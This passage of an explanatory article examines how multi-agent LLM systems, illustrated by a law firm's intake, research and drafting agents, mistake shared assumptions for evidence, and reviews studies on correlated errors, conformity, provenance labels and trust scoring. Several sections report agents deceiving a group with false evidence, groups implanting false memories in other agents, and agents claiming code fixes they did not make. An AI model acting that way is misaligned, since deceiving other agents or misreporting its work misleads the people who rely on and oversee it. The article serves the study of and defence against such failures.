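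A firm could measure this by running the research agent on three versions of the intake summary: the original, which says "English law", one with those words deleted, and one that correctly says "Scots law". Suppose the agent wrongly answers "six years" in 95 of 100 runs with the original, 70 with the words deleted, and 5 with the correct law. Deleting the words would then prevent 25 of the 95 errors, while reading the contract and passing on its governing-law clause would prevent 90.

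## What agreement between agents proves

By the time the firm's letter is ready, the intake, research and drafting agents all treat the client's contract as governed by English law. A lawyer who reads the file may take their agreement as a reason to believe it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Several agents agree that English law governs.
2. Each agent is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake does not make another's more likely.
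3. Therefore English law probably governs.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the case for trusting agreement to the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and better than chance, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But agents' errors are often not independent, and the file that records their agreement rarely shows whether they are.

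*From Spark to Fire* calls agents' agreement a *false consensus* when most of them keep relying on a false statement. A lawyer can't tell a false consensus from a true one by reading the file alone.

### One clue counted four times

Suppose the odds for English law start at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The client's email has a London address in its signature, and such an address is twice as common when English law governs as when another law does. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

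$$1.5 \times 2 = 3, \qquad \frac{3}{3+1} = 75\%.$$

Now four agents each give the London address as a reason for English law, and the orchestrator counts each mention as a new clue:

$$1.5 \times 2^4 = 24, \qquad \frac{24}{24+1} = 96\%.$$

The correct probability is still 75%, because all four agents used the same signature. The apparent chance of error has fallen from 25% to 4%, although no new evidence has appeared since the first mention.

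This can change what the firm does. In the earlier calculation, a 15-minute question to the client was worth asking whenever the chance of error exceeded about 3%. A fifth mention of the address would raise the odds to 48 to 1 and lower the apparent chance of error to about 2%. The orchestrator would then skip the question, even though asking it would still save an hour and three-quarters on average.

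To avoid the mistake, the orchestrator has to ask how much each report adds to the earlier ones. With $E$ for English law, $N$ for any other law and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the reports, the full rule is

$$\frac{P(E \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(N \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(N)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1},E)}{P(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1},N)}.$$

Once the first report exists, a copy of it is equally likely whichever law governs the contract, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A report based on separate evidence can keep its full ratio. Many cases fall in between, such as when two agents read the same blurred scan of the contract. The second reading protects against a misread word, but not against the scan being an early draft.

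A language model that reads four matching reports may not give each one full weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement was "sub-additive", meaning that several agreeing messages moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. The 96% is therefore the result a simple counting program would produce, not a forecast of how a model would respond. But the same study found that models adopted a source's errors more often when those errors matched answers they already favoured. If the research agent defaults to English law, it may adopt that error more readily than other errors.

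### Shared sources and shared models

The agents in the double-counting example share a source, but their agreement can look better supported than it is if each gives a different explanation. The research agent cites the Limitation Act and the drafting agent cites the date of the breach, but both conclusions fail if English law doesn't apply.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that all read one feed of true fragments, which together suggested a false rumour. The agents accepted the rumour more than half the time when they decided by majority vote, and acceptance stayed above half when a judge who could read the original material reviewed their reports. A reviewer with access to the sources therefore still needs to check whether they support the connection the agents have drawn.

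Agents can also make the same mistake without sharing a document or exchanging a message. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The models' majority vote matched that label on only 72.0% of all the pairs. On the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, the match rate rose to 90.9%, but it would have been 99.99% if equally accurate models had made their errors independently.

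A formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as a number of independent votes. If $n$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The $n$ judges count as $n$ votes when $\bar\rho = 0$ and as one vote when $\bar\rho = 1$. As $n$ grows, the effective number of votes approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so at Kohli's correlation of 0.39, any number of similar judges would count as at most about 2.6 votes.

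*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to models that chose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
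| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*: model and prompt combinations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the table come from different companies and were each right about 92% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from several providers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, and the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlations were 0.40 within one provider and 0.42 across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when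 they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate.

Hossain and colleagues warn that a panel's effective number of votes does not predict the accuracy of its majority vote. In their results on one dataset, the three leading models were 93.3% accurate by majority vote, while the mixed panel of 11, with nearly three times as many effective votes, was 91.5% accurate. The *SynthAVE* panel also beat each of its members, though it was worth only 2.6 votes. A firm can use the effective number to correct its confidence in a unanimous panel, but if it chose agents to maximise that number, it might end up with worse agents.

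These judges all had the material they needed to answer, but the firm's agents don't have the contract, so they can only fall back on a default. In Wang and Suresh's audit, all seven models shared the same default for prompts in English. Agreement from a tenth model that has not seen the contract would probably add very little evidence.

### When an agent defers to the group

Communication is another source of shared error, because an agent may give up a right answer when others disagree. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this by running the same agents with and without communication. They combined four small open models with five prompting styles to make 20 agents, and tested them on five sets of questions.

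One question set, TruthfulQA, tests for common misconceptions. When each agent read all the earlier answers in a chain, 31.7% of the agents that had been right alone became wrong, and 9.5% of those that had been wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 percentage points. These figures imply that agents working alone were right only about a fifth of the time, so there were many more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would miss how many answers had changed.

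Huang and colleagues also estimated what makes two agents succeed and fail together. Pairs that did not communicate had a correlation of about 0.35. Answering in a chain added 0.18 and debating added 0.12, while sharing a prompting style added less than 0.01. Telling one copy of a model to be a planner and another to be a critic may therefore do little to make their errors independent. Sharing a base model added 0.10, but this estimate is uncertain because the analysis explained the data about as well without that factor.

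In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents can implant a false memory in another agent. They named the result after the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Thirteen models each answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone, then answered them again after a conversation in which other agents supported a plausible wrong answer.

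In the generic version, the other agents had no special roles. In the role-based version, one agent proposed the wrong answer. Others supplied invented details, claimed a consensus or posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in. To test lasting memory, Xu and colleagues condensed the conversation into a summary and asked the question again with only the summary as background. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of originally right answers that became wrong.

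| Model | Generic group, same conversation | Generic group, from the summary | Role-based group, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27 | 3 | 31 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 37 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 | 48 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 85 | 99 |

Every model gave up some right answers. Summarising usually weakened the effect, but for Llama 3.1 8B it strengthened the generic group's influence. The published figures for the fourth condition, a summary of the role-based conversation, are inconsistent. GPT-5 reportedly lost 1.67% of its right answers, which could raise its error rate from 17.6% to at most 19%, but its reported error rate is 39.3%. The figures for several other models are inconsistent in the same way, so the low losses reported in that condition are weak evidence that false memories fade.

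Xu and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect. In their "cognitive anchoring" prompt, they told an agent to form its own answer first and to justify any departure from it. In their "source scrutiny" prompt, they told it to examine how the others were trying to persuade it. For GPT-4o facing the role-based group, the share of lost answers fell from 56.0% to 17.0% with anchoring and to 25.2% with scrutiny.

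They also trained a Llama model on examples of successful resistance, which reduced the share of right answers it abandoned under a misleading group from 99.5% to 18.2%. But the model also abandoned 38.5% of its right answers when the group supported them, apparently because it had learned to contradict others rather than judge them. Adding examples in which the group was right cut that figure to 1.1%, while the share abandoned under a misleading group rose slightly to 21.5%. The defences tested reduced the Mandela effect by an average of 74.4%.

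The research agent doesn't know what this client's contract says, so if it forms its own answer first, it may produce "English law" from its training. Scrutinizing the sources suits this case better, provided the agent checks which agents have read the contract and not just whether they sound manipulative.

### Pooling evidence, and relaying a false report

*When Truth Is Distributed* tested groups of five agents on 120 short stories that required discussion. In each story, someone moves an object from place to place. Each agent saw only part of the story, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents in a group were all copies of the same model, and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 each ran all the stories. Each agent recorded a private answer, then the agents exchanged what they had seen and discussed the story for three rounds.

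The study counted a group as successful when at least three of four agents chose the right place, not counting the agent that would later play the deceiver. Before the agents exchanged evidence, no group succeeded, and most answers were "unknown". Right after the exchange, about 62% of the honest groups succeeded. Three rounds of argument added about 11 points, bringing the rate to 72.5%, so most of the benefit came from sharing observations.

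When one agent with key evidence gave a false account, the success rate fell to 14.2%. About half of the failed groups settled on the false location, and the other half reached no consensus. A second agent had seen the final move and reported it truthfully, but the other agents' support for the false account peaked at 70.7% of their statements, while they endorsed the true one in about a quarter.

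In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key agent left before the discussion. If it gave no evidence before leaving, the remaining four agents succeeded in 93 of 120 stories, so they had enough information without it. If it gave false evidence first, they succeeded in only 37. By the last round of these runs, 273 of the 480 remaining agents, all honest, still referred to the false evidence and 197 endorsed it, even though the deceiver was no longer there to repeat it.

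The intake summary could persist in the same way, because "a contract claim under English law" reads like something an agent took from the contract. Replacing the intake agent after it writes the summary would not remove the summary's influence.

Extra reviewers helped only partly. When three observers without first-hand evidence joined the discussion, the number of groups that settled on the false location fell by 90%, but fewer groups found the true location. The observers made the groups more cautious but added no evidence that could correct the error. This would still help the law firm, because uncertainty in the file might prompt someone to open the contract.

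### What drops out of the discussion

A group can also lose true information it had at the start. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with 710 moral disputes and 1,044 news topics. They broke each case into short facts and used GPT-5 to mark those that could change someone's view of the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position, yes or no, and the group then discussed the question for three rounds. After each round, a language model recorded which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

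The groups mentioned nearly all the important facts before the discussion. By the end, groups of GPT-4.1 agents had dropped 54% to 73% of them, depending on the topic and on who could read whose messages. Gemini 3 groups had dropped about 23% to 38%, and Qwen 3.5 groups 22% to 30%. Meanwhile, the agents' positions became more alike.

Part of this loss comes from rewriting alone. On the news topics, GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds without reading one another dropped 19.2% of the important facts, compared with 67.8% when they all read one another. The test only records what an agent writes, so a dropped fact may still be in the agent's context. But a later agent or a lawyer who receives only the final messages cannot use it. In the firm's file, an agent may easily leave out "the email names no governing law" because it adds nothing to the drafting agent's letter.

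The final messages could therefore mislead even when everything in them was true. GPT-5 rated the facts remaining anywhere in the group as giving a misleading picture in 64.5% of the moral disputes and 58.4% of the news topics. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues chose clear moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, and groups got 19.2% of them wrong. Lost facts may not explain all of these errors, because the groups also started with assigned positions, and choosing only cases that the single model got right favors that model in the comparison.

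Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions different for longer, but they dropped about as many facts as before. Mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 59.8% of the important facts on the news topics, while groups of three GPT versions kept only 35.7%. Wan and colleagues present this difference as a benefit of diversity. But when all agents read one another, groups using only GPT-4.1, only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 kept 32%, 65% and 72%, respectively, an average of 56%. The mixed groups did about as well as that average, so the choice of model seems to matter more than the mixture.

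### When discussion improves the answer

Discussion can still be useful. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, the honest groups' success rate rose from zero to 72.5% because each agent had evidence that the others lacked. Discussion can also help when agents have the same information but can check one another's work. In Huang and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, debate corrected 54.7% of the agents that had been wrong alone and misled 5.9% of those that had been right.

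For the supply contract, discussion might be useful if three agents read different documents. One reads the contract and finds the Scottish clause. Another reads the delivery records and confirms that the loss occurred five and a half years ago. A third reads the correspondence and finds a letter from two years ago in which the supplier clearly acknowledged the debt. The acknowledgment interrupts the Scottish five-year period, so the claim may still exist. No agent could have reached this conclusion from its own document, and the first two agents together would have told the client that the claim was lost.

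In this case it helps that the agents share what they found before sharing their conclusions. If the agent with the contract had written only "probably out of time", the agent with the letter might not have realised that the letter mattered.

### Counting sources instead of votes

To judge an agreement, the orchestrator can trace each statement to the observation it rests on and count each observation once. In the firm's original file, this gives:

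| Statement | What it rests on | New evidence about the governing law |
|---|---|---|
| Intake summary: "English law" | The client's email | Only the London address, if the agent used it |
| Research note: "six years" | The intake summary | None |
| Draft letter: "in time" | The summary and the note | None |
| Memory entry: "client: English law" | The finished file | None |

The four agreeing statements contain at most one weak clue between them. The odds are therefore 3 to 1 if the agent had that clue, and remain 1.5 to 1 if it just guessed. A copy of the signed contract would be stronger evidence than all four statements combined, even though it is a single source.

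This method needs a record of where each statement came from, and telling a model that some reports share a source is not a complete substitute. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that instructions against double counting can also weaken evidence that is not a copy. It cites an earlier finding that statements about sources reduced the effect of separate documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, so a clue that should double the odds would multiply them by about 1.8 to 1.9. That loss is small compared with the error of counting one clue four times, but a program could avoid the loss by grouping the reports by source before the model reads them. Some of the systems the study describes do this by keeping one report from each group.

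Counting sources is too simple when they are partly dependent. Two letters from the client are separate documents, but if the same employee wrote both from memory, the second adds less evidence than a letter from the supplier would. The orchestrator can give the second letter a smaller likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, but someone still has to estimate that ratio.

### Estimating confidence from the communication graph

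When agents answer many similar questions, a program can use past results to estimate how strongly their agreement supports an answer. Huang and colleagues built CAGE-CAL to do this, having observed that the share of agents who give an answer can understate or overstate the evidence for it. Even a modest lead is good evidence on questions where wrong agents scatter across many different answers. But communication sometimes leads agents to converge on one wrong answer, and then a large majority is poor evidence.

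CAGE-CAL draws two graphs of the same agents for each question. One describes their answers after communication, and the other their answers when each worked alone. The links record which agents could read one another and how often two agents were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The program also groups agents that share a model, a prompting style or an answer. A neural network turns the graphs into lists of numbers, $h^T$ with communication and $h^0$ without, and estimates the probability that the group's answer is right from

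$$z = [\,h^T,\; h^0,\; h^T - h^0,\; b\,],$$

where $b$ identifies the set of questions. The difference $h^T - h^0$ represents what communication changed.

Huang and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. They also measured how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC in per cent.

| Confidence based on | Average gap (points) | AUROC |
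|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 18.0 | 72.8 |
| Share of votes, rescaled using past results | 7.0 | 72.6 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, an earlier method that analyses disagreement | 7.1 | 73.5 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 83.6 |

Rescaling fixes most of the overconfidence but barely helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, and CAGE-CAL's largest gains are in telling them apart. CAGE-CAL also performed well on communication patterns missing from its training data, with an AUROC of 82.2. When Huang and colleagues used its confidence to choose among the answers that different patterns produced, accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best single pattern.

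Most of the improvement comes from representing the agents as a graph. The graph after communication alone gave an AUROC of 81.3, and adding the graph without communication raised it by only 0.6 points, so running every agent a second time may not be worth the extra computation. The program also needs many past questions with known answers, which a law firm rarely has.

CAGE-CAL would also miss the intake agent's assumption if the firm gave the intake summary to every agent as the question. The agents would then read "English law" whether or not they communicated, so their agreement would look the same in both runs. The firm would get a better comparison by giving each agent the client's original email instead of the summary. If some agents then ask for the contract, the earlier agreement came from the summary. If they all still assume English law, they may share that default.

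## Labels that record where a claim came from

The orchestrator needs a record of each statement's *provenance* (where it came from and what happened to it on the way) to count sources instead of votes. This record can be a short label passed along with the statement.

Each claim needs its own label. The intake summary contains the date of the breach, which the client reported, and "English law", which was a guess. A single label for the whole summary would give the client's email as the source of both and make the guess look as well founded as the date.

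### A label for "English law"

An honest label for the intake agent's assumption might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What it tells a later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | English law governs the supply contract | What exactly the other fields describe |
| Introduced by | Intake agent | The claim did not come from the client |
| Verification status | Assumed; nobody has opened the contract | A check is still due |
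| Evidence | None; the client's email names no law | The email does not count as a source for this claim |
| Scope | The company; supply contract; time limit for suing | Where the claim may be used |
| Date | 5 October 2026 | Which documents the firm had at the time |
| History | Created by the intake agent; no changes | Whether anyone has reworded or corrected the claim |

At the first handoff, the research agent receives this record, R1, and adds its own. At the second, the drafting agent does the same.

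| Record | Claim | Status | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, intake agent | English law governs the supply contract | Assumed | Nothing |
| R2, research agent | The time limit is six years | Inferred | R1; section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980 |
| R3, drafting agent | The claim is in time | Inferred | R2; the date of the breach, which the client reported |

R3 does not mention English law, but a program can follow the last column from R3 to R2 to R1 and find the assumption. Someone who read only R3 would see the status "inferred" and miss it, so the label should also show the weakest status among everything the claim depends on, which here is "assumed". If someone reads the contract and corrects R1, a program can use the same links to find R2 and R3, which then need to be rechecked.

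### The PROV vocabulary

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general vocabulary for recording where information came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, explains that PROV describes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a document, an activity is something that happens, and an agent is whoever is responsible, such as a person or a program. Activities use some entities and generate others. An entity can also be derived from another or be a revision of it, and it can become invalid.

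In the example, the client's email and the intake summary are entities. Writing the summary is an activity that used the email and generated the summary, and the intake agent carried it out. The summary derives from the email.

All of this is true even though the email never mentions English law. PROV records how one document led to another, but it has no relation to show whether the first supports or contradicts the second, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues add "support" and "contradict" relations for language model agents. Without them, a complete and accurate history can still make a guess look sourced. The evidence field in the firm's label therefore has to state whether the email supports the claim, not just that the agent read it.

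### Labels the model writes and labels the software keeps

The software around a model can record some of these fields by itself, such as which agent ran, when it ran, what text it received and what it produced. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call such records "instrumented". They call a record "declared" if the agent reports it, for example by citing a source, and "inferred" if a person or another model judges it afterwards. They consider declared records the weakest.

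That the email supports "English law" can only be declared or inferred, because it depends on what the two texts mean. The software's log shows that the email was in the intake agent's context, but not what the agent relied on. The agent may have guessed "English law" from the London address in the signature or from the model's training.

An agent's declaration can easily be wrong. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* examined ten cases in which agents in a working system (2026) claimed to have fixed a fault in code. Four of the claims failed a mechanical check that looked for the named piece of code and the place that calls it. Two of these gave the wrong location, so a failed check doesn't always mean there was no fix. Ten claims from one system are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show why the label "checked" should not be accepted on the agent's word.

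The software can test some declarations against its own log. If the label on R1 reads "checked against the contract" and no agent has opened the contract, the label is false. A log entry showing that an agent opened the contract doesn't prove the label true, since the agent may have misread the clause.

The software can also attach the label, so that the model writes only "R1" and the software adds the stored fields, unchanged, to whatever the next agent receives. In Kwon's study of memory stores, the numerical representation used for search still separated hedged from unhedged statements perfectly, but the hedge disappeared when a language model rewrote the text. A label stored outside that text would not be rewritten.

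The log needs protection against tampering if anyone outside the firm will rely on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few reports of traces that reveal whether they were later altered.

### Unsupported claims through five stages

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested what happens when models have to copy the label. They used claims that annotators of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, had marked as having too little evidence to confirm or refute. The published percentages are consistent with 500 claims, each run three times. Each claim passed through five agents in turn, and each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence.

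The five models were small and open: Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In one arrangement, the same model filled all five stages, and Cao and Dou averaged the results over the five models. In the other, the claim always passed from Qwen to Gemma to Llama to Mistral to Granite.

In the text version, each agent received only the previous agent's text and wrote plain text. In the record version, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned the claim and these fields as JSON.

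A separate language model compared each output $C_i$ with the original claim $C_0$. It counted the two as equivalent if each implied the other with a probability of at least 0.30, and the probability of a contradiction was below 0.65:

$$p_{ent}(C_i, C_0) \ge 0.30, \qquad p_{ent}(C_0, C_i) \ge 0.30, \qquad p_{con}(C_i, C_0) < 0.65.$$

An output that implied the original but also added something counted as expanded. Cao and Dou chose the thresholds using 145 outputs whose labels a person had reviewed. All figures in the table are percentages.

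| Result | One model, text | One model, record | Mixed models, text | Mixed models, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent after stage 1 | 74.7 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Equivalent after stage 5 | 62.7 | 97.0 | 31.3 | 95.7 |
| Expanded after stage 5 | 14.7 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
| Shortened after stage 5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Contradicted after stage 5 | 11.4 | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.1 |
| Original claim lost after stage 5 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 |
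| Unsupported share of the final details | 31.1 | 2.1 | 59.0 | 2.9 |

When the same model was used at every stage with records, over 96% of outputs at each stage were equivalent to the original. The mixed sequence gained even more from the records because it had deteriorated so badly without them. Without records, its largest fall came at the fourth stage, where Mistral was used and equivalence dropped from 79.3% to 41.6%. Mistral was always fourth, so the design can't show whether the model or its position caused the drop.

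These figures measure only whether a claim stayed the same. "English law governs" would get a perfect score if five agents copied it exactly, even if it were false. The experiment also ended with the fifth summary, so it did not test whether an agent would rely on a claim labeled unsupported.

### Did the output format cause the gain?

The record version changed two things at once, giving the agents information about the claim and a form to fill in. Because the original claims are short, a model asked to summarise one may add background, while a model filling in a "claim" field may copy the sentence.

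With one model throughout, the two versions already differed by 23 percentage points at the first stage, before any agent had read another agent's output. That is about two-thirds of the final 34-point difference, so most of the gain can't come from preserving the claim's history between agents. The format may explain the early difference, but so may the support status, if a model adds less detail to a claim it has been told is unsupported.

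The records also seem to have helped after the first stage, when equivalence fell by another 12 points with plain text but by only 1 point with records. In the mixed sequence, nearly all the difference arose after the first stage. But the agents in the record version filled in a form at every stage, so these later differences don't measure the value of the label alone either.

A third version, with the same form but only the claim field, would test whether the form alone keeps the wording stable. Equivalence near 97% would show that it does. Cao and Dou did not run this test, and they leave the contribution of individual components to future work. Their result is good evidence for passing claims in separate fields, but weaker evidence that agents understood or used the provenance in those fields.

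### How many labels survive

Cao and Dou also checked whether each agent returned its label complete. The output had to be valid JSON with a claim in it, and the support status, source, evidence and transmission history all had to match what the agent had received. With one model throughout, between 84% and 94% of outputs passed at each stage. If passing at one stage were independent of passing at the others, the share of labels that survived all five would be

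$$0.905 \times 0.843 \times 0.919 \times 0.936 \times 0.915 \approx 0.60.$$

If the stages fail independently, about four labels in ten would be damaged. They may not be independent, since a claim that is hard to fit into the form at one stage may be hard to fit at every stage. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 84% of the labels would survive, and if each failure hit a different label, 52% would.

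In the mixed sequence, Mistral returned a complete label in 64.6% of cases and each of the other four models did so in at least 99.7%. About 64% of labels therefore survived all five stages, an estimate that hardly depends on whether losses at different stages were independent. Granite, the fifth model, scored 99.9%, but only because Cao and Dou compared its output with the label supplied at that stage. A high score at the last stage therefore doesn't mean that the label survived the earlier ones intact.

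Having ordinary software carry the label would avoid these losses, because it can easily copy a field exactly. The model is better used to judge whether the email supports the claim.

### MAP-Graph: trust from ancestry

*MAP-Graph* is a shared memory in which the software keeps the links between records. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed it so that a summary can't hide a private, untrusted or withdrawn source. When an agent searches the memory, the system first removes every record the agent has no permission to read. It then follows each remaining record back to its sources and calculates a trust score between 0 and 1:

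$$\rho = S \cdot I \cdot F \cdot P \cdot V \cdot A.$$

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Trust in the sources | The lowest trust label among them, or 0.80 if the record has no known source |
| $I$ | Problems among the ancestors | 1, multiplied by 0.25 for untrusted or poisoned, 0.45 for private and 0.15 for revoked material |
| $F$ | Loss through rewriting | 1, less 0.08 for an agent's message, 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each later transformation; at least 0.35 |
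| $P$ | Permission to read | 1 or 0 |
| $V$ | Support from highly trusted ancestors | 1, plus 0.05 for each, up to 1.20 |
| $A$ | Reliability of the writing agent | 0.95 by default |

The system multiplies this score by the record's similarity to the query and returns the five best records.

The system assesses the records again when an agent proposes an action, because a source that is good enough for an internal answer may not be good enough for a payment. If the action is high-risk and any supporting record has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, the system blocks the action. If no usable record supports a medium- or high-risk action, it requests a new check or asks the user. Otherwise, it compares the highest trust score among the supporting records with a threshold: 0.30 for an answer, 0.85 for a high-risk action and 0.60 for anything else.

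Suppose the client's email has a trust label of 0.80. With only the deduction for an agent's message applied, the claim "English law governs" scores 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.70. That score is high enough for an answer or a routine action but too low for a high-risk action, such as sending a letter telling the client that it can wait.

But the letter also rests on the Limitation Act. A record taken directly from the Act, with a trust label of 1, scores at least 0.95. Because the system uses the highest score, the Act would put the letter above the threshold even though the letter also needs the unverified premise. The system should use the lowest score when every premise is necessary.

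The score also can't distinguish the guess from the facts around it. "The breach occurred five and a half years ago" gets the same 0.70 because it came from the same email through the same agent, even though the client did write it. MAP-Graph takes its trust labels as given and does not check whether a source supports a claim.

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 artificial tasks in office work, software engineering and research, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Each task ended with a proposed action that the system should allow, block, redact or send back for checking. A task counted as a success if the system allowed a permissible action or intervened in any way against an impermissible one.

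MAP-Graph succeeded on 95.0% of tasks. The best alternative by this measure, a version with flat labels, succeeded on 74.7%. It had the same kinds of metadata but checked only each record's own label, without tracing the record's ancestors. MAP-Graph chose the exact response in 72.7% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for flat labels. MAP-Graph also allowed a forbidden action in only 1.5% of tasks, compared with 20.8%, without refusing more harmless requests.

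The size of this advantage depends heavily on the model. Wang, Yan and colleagues compared three models on a subset of 540 tasks, and the table shows the percentage of tasks that ended in a forbidden action.

| Model | Shared memory without labels | Flat labels | MAP-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 22.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

With Llama and GLM, flat labels prevented more than half of the forbidden actions, and tracing ancestors added only about a point. With GLM, flat labels also had a higher success rate than tracing ancestors, 88.9% against 86.3%.

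Removing the check before action raised the rate of forbidden actions from 1.5% to 27.0% on the full set, while removing the trust score raised it to only 8.6%. All 41 forbidden actions that MAP-Graph let through came from the tasks that varied the risk of the action. The firm's problem also comes from differences in risk, since the same premise may be good enough for a fee estimate but too weak for a deadline.

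The tasks were built from templates and came with correct labels for trust, permission and risk. An office would have to supply those labels itself, and the intake agent would probably not label its own guess "untrusted". Each system also ran only once.

### Grading each transmitter

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) uses a method from the study of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Scholars attached an *isnād* to each report, listing the chain of people who had passed it on. They also kept records of how reliable each person was, a discipline called *rijāl*. Raja's framework treats every source, program, model version and human contributor as a transmitter and grades each one as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected.

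A chain gets the grade of its weakest member. If $g(n_i, d)$ is the grade of transmitter $n_i$ in subject $d$,

$$G = \min_i g(n_i, d).$$

A chain with a missing step counts as weak at best, however good the other steps are. Each agent has a separate grade for each subject, so it could be reliable on dates and weak on governing law. A new version of a model starts without a grade. A second chain can raise a claim's grade only if it shares no transmitter, model family or original source with the first, so a copy of the intake summary would not qualify.

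The framework checks the content separately, because a reliable chain can carry a false statement. The result can be "consistent", "contradiction" or "unverifiable". If every transmitter in the chain is reliable, the system serves a consistent claim directly, serves an unverifiable one with a caveat and sends a contradiction to a person. If the chain is complete but one transmitter is ungraded or only acceptable, the system serves a consistent claim with a caveat and holds any other claim for a person to review. If a transmitter is weak, the system holds or quarantines the claim whatever the content check found. If a transmitter is rejected, the system rejects the claim.

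Taking the minimum avoids the problem with MAP-Graph's highest score, but the intake agent's assumption could still get through, because a transmitter's grade describes its past work and a usually careful agent can still guess. If all three agents have good records on contract law, the chain is graded reliable. Nothing in the file contradicts "English law" either, so the client would be safe only if the content check returned "unverifiable" and someone acted on the caveat.

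Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. Four simulated transmitters corrupted known shares of the claims they handled (1%, 2%, 15% and 18%), and the system inferred their grades by auditing samples. It quarantined 4,057 claims, 29% of the test set, all of which had passed through a transmitter graded "rejected". The system therefore applied its rule correctly, but most of the quarantined claims were probably sound, because the rejected transmitter had corrupted only 15% of its claims.

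The audits graded three of the four transmitters about right but never graded the fourth, which had the highest error rate. Raja explains that the sample included too few of its claims. But the fourth transmitter was one of two text-extraction programs, and the design assigned claims to the two at random, so it should have received about half. Whatever the cause, an audit that leaves a transmitter ungraded can miss the worst one in the system.

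In the main comparison, the framework served no corrupted claims, but it served at most 4.8% of all claims. Other grading settings raised this to 10%. The content check kept the share low because it compared words rather than meanings and returned "unverifiable" for most real sentences. Raja therefore could not compare the framework with a simpler method at the same share of claims served, and does not claim that the framework would do better.

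### When a label is ignored or believed too readily

A correct label doesn't help if the next agent ignores it, as several models did with the passive tags in Kwon's tests. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions, another source's prediction, and a statement of how often that source was right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and an answer from a source that is never right must be wrong. Both models still shifted substantially towards the prediction in each case. They also shifted more when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%, so they were not treating the number as a measure of evidence.

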